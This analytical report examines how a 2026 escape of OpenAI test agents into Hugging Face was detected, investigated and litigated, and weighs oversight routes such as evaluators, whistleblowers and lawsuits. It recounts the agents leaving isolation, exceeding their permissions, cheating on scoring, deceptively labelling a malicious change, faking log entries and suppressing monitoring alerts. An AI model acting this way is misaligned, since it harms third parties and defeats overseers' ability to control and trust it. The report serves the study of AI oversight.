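0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

If a state can also stop the model and would independently do so half the time, the chance that someone stops it rises to 76%. If the state instead relies on the same evaluator's report, the chance is 69%, and it could never exceed 80% even if both governments were always willing to act. A second authority with the power to stop models is useful, and more useful if it has its own source of information, but it would also stop more safe models by mistake.

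Pluralists should admit that states lack the federal government's secret intelligence about weapons and its power to negotiate with other countries, and that a race between companies in several states needs a rule that covers them all. The case for California regulating AI is mostly practical. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin argues that the state can act sooner than Congress, which would have to overcome a presidential veto, and that developers couldn't move their researchers out of the state within months. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so Congress is less likely to override strong state laws with weak federal ones. Wiblin thinks a court challenge is now the bigger risk.

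### What the developer alone knows

The eleven arrangements in the first table draw on far fewer sources of information than their variety suggests. Three (the reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union) depend entirely on what the developer writes. Another four (federal testing, the White House accord, the embedded assessors and California's voluntary audits) depend on access that the developer can refuse or on an auditor it can choose.

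Only the remaining four can bring out information against the developer's wishes. Two of them protect whistleblowers, so they work only if an employee sees the danger and takes the risk of reporting it. Lawsuits usually begin after the harm. Only the European Commission's power to examine models lets a public authority act on its own initiative before anyone is hurt, and the Commission is thousands of miles from most of the developers.

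The count gives a six-person team inside Anthropic the same weight as a voluntary audit that may never take place, so it doesn't measure how much each arrangement reveals. An embedded assessor probably learns more in a week than a state office learns from a year of reports. But a developer that wanted to hide a danger could close seven of the eleven routes, or give them the same false account.

The proposed SAFE AI Act would send government evaluators into the companies. California's plan would give licensed verifiers a right to enough access and have them give the state their unredacted findings. The plan would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 48 hours. Even critics of Anthropic's draft bill praise its provisions on access for evaluators, so it might make dangers easier to find, though also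 harder to stop.

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite weakness. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a reported incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. But incidents during structured testing don't count, and the Act covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast notes that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The department might therefore not have received the report it needed to order a shutdown.

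Even an evaluator with full access relies on the developer's own records to learn which models exist and what they have been doing. Some information also appears in records outside the company. California's report would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and officials could compare the total with the records of chip suppliers, data centres and electricity companies. Those records would show how much computing power a developer had bought, but not how the developer had used it.

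## How the 2026 Hugging Face break-in was found, investigated and answered

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its AI models could hack computers. Hundreds of agents running on those models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. They spent about two and a half days in its systems, and OpenAI did not realise what they had done until a week later.

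The agents obtained passwords, internal data and five customer datasets, but they injured nobody. The incident is useful evidence because almost every route of correction had a chance to respond, and the people involved left dated records. It can show what each route contributed, though a single case isn't enough to establish how often each one works.

| Date (2026) | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
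| May | METR | Warned that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale |
| Late May | OpenAI staff | Saw agents sending one another messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff | Investigated an alarm and let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI staff | Found that agents had taken over an internal service, rebuilt it and restarted the tests |
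| 13 July | Hugging Face | Shut the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI | Traced the break-in to its own agents and said so publicly |
| Early August | 15 state attorneys general | Demanded that OpenAI keep its records and stop the testing |
| 26 August | METR with Redwood Research; OpenAI | Published separate reports |
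| September | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation |
| 17 September | New York's attorney general | Asked AI workers to report dangerous conduct |
| 1 October | OpenAI | Dismissed three safety researchers |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI |

### Warnings before the break-in

For a risk report published in May, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could hide a large rogue deployment from a company that was looking for it, but it expected more robust ones to become much more plausible within months. It also found that agents given hard tasks often deceived people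 or exceeded their permissions, and that the companies' monitoring varied in quality.

METR had identified the main elements of the July incident two months before it happened, although its warning did not match exactly because OpenAI had launched the agents itself for an approved test. But METR had studied the companies with their permission and had no power to make them act on its findings.

OpenAI's own staff had more specific warnings, which OpenAI described in a technical report in August. In late May, a team at the company saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents taking the same hacking test that later led to the break-in, and the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after another alarm, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator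 control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had found a new way to reach the internet through the service.

OpenAI therefore noticed its agents misbehaving at least three times before the break-in. It went wrong in judging what the signs meant and in deciding whether to stop the test. OpenAI admits that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the agents' message board or its significance. Boeing had a similar problem. Several reviewers knew that a test pilot had responded slowly to MCAS, but the engineer who approved the stronger version of MCAS did not know this.

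The warnings probably look clearer now than they did then. A hacking test is likely to set off security alarms even when nothing is wrong, which may be why the staff on call let the test continue.

The test environment also had a common-cause weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but the agents used one shared service to get past both barriers. In its August report, OpenAI concluded that companies need several overlapping controls that are independent of one another.

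### Who noticed first

Hugging Face was the first to detect the break-in. Its security system, which uses language models to pick out serious threats from its many daily alerts, flagged the intrusion while the agents were still active. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company and that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know which model the attacker had used.

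In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally", which made the order of events hard to see. The August report gives a fuller sequence. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged a separate problem: agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating those attacks, staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face about the passwords on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

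The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives yet another account. It says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. By OpenAI's dates, its own alarm on 19 July came before Hugging Face informed it, but that alarm was about a different attack and came three days after Hugging Face had gone public.

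Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the culprit by comparing records. Hugging Face could see the attack but not who was behind it, and OpenAI had records of the agents but had not noticed where they had gone. This is the episode's best example of two oversight routes each supplying what the other lacked.

Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim, with its own AI specialists and enough computing power to run a large model. When it first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A victim with fewer resources might not have been able to switch.

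### Was OpenAI obliged to report it?

OpenAI disclosed its role one day after making the connection, though probably no AI law required it to. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it covers most kinds of incident only if someone has died or been injured. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. The European duties cover models on the European market, but an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the hacking. It is less clear whether those duties applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, because OpenAI sells it to the public.

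OpenAI probably had little choice in practice but to be open. Hugging Face had already told the public and the police about the attack, and it had evidence pointing to OpenAI. OpenAI deserves some credit for its speed, but the case is weak evidence of how open a developer would be if its agents had left the victim no such evidence.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta had approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement whose security commitments included an internal committee to review the safety of each model. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summarising a Politico report.

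### Questions from the press and 15 states

Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of July, security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to publish more. Hugging Face had just released a detailed technical account, while OpenAI had added only a short update to its first announcement.

In early August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). They demanded that it preserve its records, protect employees from retaliation and stop the testing until it could show that the tests were safe. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the announcement from Pennsylvania's attorney general, describes an experimental model that OpenAI had "released" in July. The model was in fact internal, so even officials with legal powers did not yet have the basic facts right.

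The letter was a demand, not an order, and it came after OpenAI had blocked the hacking test on 20 July and stopped using the main model on 25 July. Its request to preserve records may have been more useful, because a company that destroys evidence after such a warning can expect trouble in a later lawsuit.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compared OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, with Hugging Face's account. OpenAI's report was longer but less technical. It contained no code and none of the agents' real messages, although OpenAI had shown some of them at a security conference three weeks earlier. It also left out the exact instructions staff had given the agents. Those instructions matter because an agent that misunderstands its task is a different problem from one that knowingly breaks the rules.

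The outside investigators partly filled that gap. They found that the instructions clearly restricted agents to attacking their target through one specified weakness, and that agents discussed this limit at length and then worked hard to get around it.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, carried out the outside investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its terms in detail.

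| Condition | What the investigators had | What they could not examine |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Most of the records in person |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | The first signs in May, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July |
| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI | Whether its safeguards, internal investigation and repairs were adequate |
| Main model | Records of what it had done | How it would behave in other situations, because OpenAI had locked it away |
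| Data | About 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI's systems directly |
| Publication | A report of their own | Details that OpenAI redacted |

OpenAI asked for one of the seven questions, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was fair, and the design had contributed. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets were impossible to break into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. But the investigators could examine only the faults of the test, which outsiders had designed, and not OpenAI's supervision of it.

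OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation. METR states at the top of its report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the text. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, and METR paraphrased the rest.

More troublingly, METR admits in a footnote that its investigators knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. METR took no fee, unlike Gujarat's auditors, who depended on factories for their income. But it depends on AI companies for access, which they can withdraw as easily as a factory can change auditors.

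### Using one of the suspects to analyse the evidence

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments AI models process. So the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The same model accounted for about 5% of the activity they were investigating.

These analysis agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and given the change a harmless-sounding label. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked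 a second analysis agent to check, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying.

This resembles the bias of AI judges towards answers like their own, though one example can't show that the model was lenient because it was reviewing a related model. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents lied, but could not rule it out. A model from another company might have been somewhat more independent, but using one would probably have required sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor.

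The agents under investigation had also tried to tamper with the evidence. METR found that agents had successfully faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though these were all small and obvious trials. By 19 July agents had administrator access to the system that held their messages, and OpenAI did not copy those messages until the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the messages, but can't be certain.

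Critics argue that OpenAI imposed very restrictive terms and then took credit for an independent investigation. They want the law to require that neutral investigators get access after serious incidents like that of the NTSB, the federal agency that examined the 737 MAX crashes. The comparison is apt because the NTSB concluded that Boeing had relied on poor safety assumptions, and OpenAI's terms excluded findings of that kind.

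The investigation found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated when they were meant to be isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR also contradicted OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in July, and again in August, that they had been trying to find the solutions to the test. METR found that they had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. They were guarding against a check on their methods that OpenAI had never installed. METR's account is more alarming for overseers, because agents that try to mislead a checker are harder to supervise than agents that try to copy an answer. However, OpenAI reported little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

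OpenAI also became more open as the investigation went on. At first it planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had sent it. From this it estimated that the transcripts it had received covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. The test would probably have exposed any attempt to withhold transcripts from a large share of the agents.

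METR's account of what the agents did between 8 and 13 July is therefore fairly reliable. But the investigators had no mandate to find out why OpenAI let the test continue after the June alarm, and the public has only OpenAI's explanation for that.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the investigation. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) describes all three as instrumental in investigating the break-in.

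Korbak said that OpenAI gave him one reason, the way he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that it suspected him of leaking secrets, which he denies doing.

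OpenAI's research leaders replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They also said that OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces their statement.

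*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside researcher. It says OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with the researcher to delete messages automatically. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* identifies the researcher as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who had worked on the investigation. It reports that OpenAI began looking for a leak after a September article about a new model, Astra, whose design was said to make its reasoning less visible to people.

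OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. AI companies have good reason to protect designs that rivals would like to copy. Anthropic also keeps its model designs from the METR staff who work inside the company. Self-deleting messages could be an ordinary security precaution or an attempt to hide a leak.

But Astra's design was both a commercial secret and a safety issue. If a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to read, it weakens one of the main ways to catch misbehaviour, so outside evaluators need to know about it. A rule against discussing designs with outsiders can keep evaluators from learning about the changes that matter most, even if nobody intends it to.

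The dismissals may also discourage other OpenAI employees from speaking openly to auditors. METR's investigators relied on interviews with nine OpenAI researchers to understand how the company had assembled the data. Wang now fears that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Employees could be afraid even if OpenAI had a good reason for the dismissals, because they have seen no written explanation of what is allowed. They have reason to be cautious, since most named employees who exposed corporate fraud suffered retaliation. SB 53 may not protect them, because it covers warnings to public authorities and not private conversations with an evaluator.

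Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that the three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October, urging the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Instead, OpenAI gave METR embedded access in November. It is much harder to observe whether employees still speak to METR as freely as before.

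### California's lawsuit

State officials also sought information that OpenAI had not volunteered. Gurrieri's (2026) *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* reports that on 17 September New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report dangerous or unlawful conduct. Her office could not yet use the RAISE Act, but it could use existing laws on data security and hacking. Bonta opened a formal investigation in California the same month and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that his office also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

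California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoena with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its business arm in San Francisco. It makes two claims, which International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains:

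- Unfair competition covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California says that OpenAI assured the public it kept its tests under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping.
- Public nuisance covers conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. California says that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

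Both claims rest on laws that apply to any business, which lets the state act before anyone is hurt but makes the outcome harder to predict. For the nuisance claim, the state has to argue that an attack on one company shows a danger to the public at large. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI knew when it described its tests as safe. OpenAI's own report may be the state's best evidence of this, because it records the warnings of May and June.

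That creates a conflict between two routes. OpenAI's August report helped other companies understand what had gone wrong, but it may now count against OpenAI in court. Lawyers at any developer are likely to notice this and may recommend vaguer reports. A legal duty to disclose would reduce the problem, because developers could not avoid the risk by staying silent.

California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the time the state sued, OpenAI had told the public about only 27 of these incidents, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

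An agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website could count as a loss of control, so the figure does not mean that OpenAI's agents carried out 80 cyberattacks, though Bonta's office has described the cases as "cyber incidents". To judge whether 80 is a lot, we would need to know how many tests OpenAI ran and how often the same thing happens at other companies. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bonta's office says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such incidents.

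California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is about what METR's investigators used in AI credit in six days. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but a binding order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

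OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab". This is partly right. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems broke into places they should not have. The reply doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI ignored its own warnings, but it points to a weakness of regulating by lawsuit, since an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

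### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the hacking test within about a day of the July alarm. It later cut high-risk tests off from the internet and isolated them more strictly. It also extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and testing, and connected the monitors to a system that can call staff at any hour. If staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

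OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for. An earlier alarm would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the alarm of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, did not prevent it.

California's account of a later episode suggests that stopping agents is still harder than detecting them. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, whereas the alarm that led to the earlier agents' discovery came 11 days after they first contacted the internet in July. But the September run allegedly continued for another two hours until people intervened. OpenAI had said in August that it was still building tools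 to stop tests automatically.

Monitoring can also fail. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). METR did not investigate the repairs, so its findings don't show whether they work.

No authority ordered these changes. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could end the test they came from. METR could publish, and the 15 states could make demands. California may eventually win an order, but it filed suit almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure. Publicity and the threat of legal action may have encouraged the later reforms, though OpenAI took its first emergency measures before the public knew it was involved. As in the pollution cases, the harm fell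 on others. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or on its products, so customers had little commercial reason to apply pressure.

Nearly everything outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from OpenAI's records. METR analysed transcripts OpenAI supplied, journalists compared reports OpenAI had written or helped with, and California's figure of 80 is OpenAI's own count. The main exception is Hugging Face's own evidence, from which it reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. California also cites incidents at other organisations, including the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, which may have records of their own. But a victim can record only what reaches its systems. When agents attacked OpenAI's own network on 19 July, there was no outside victim whose records could be checked against the company's account.
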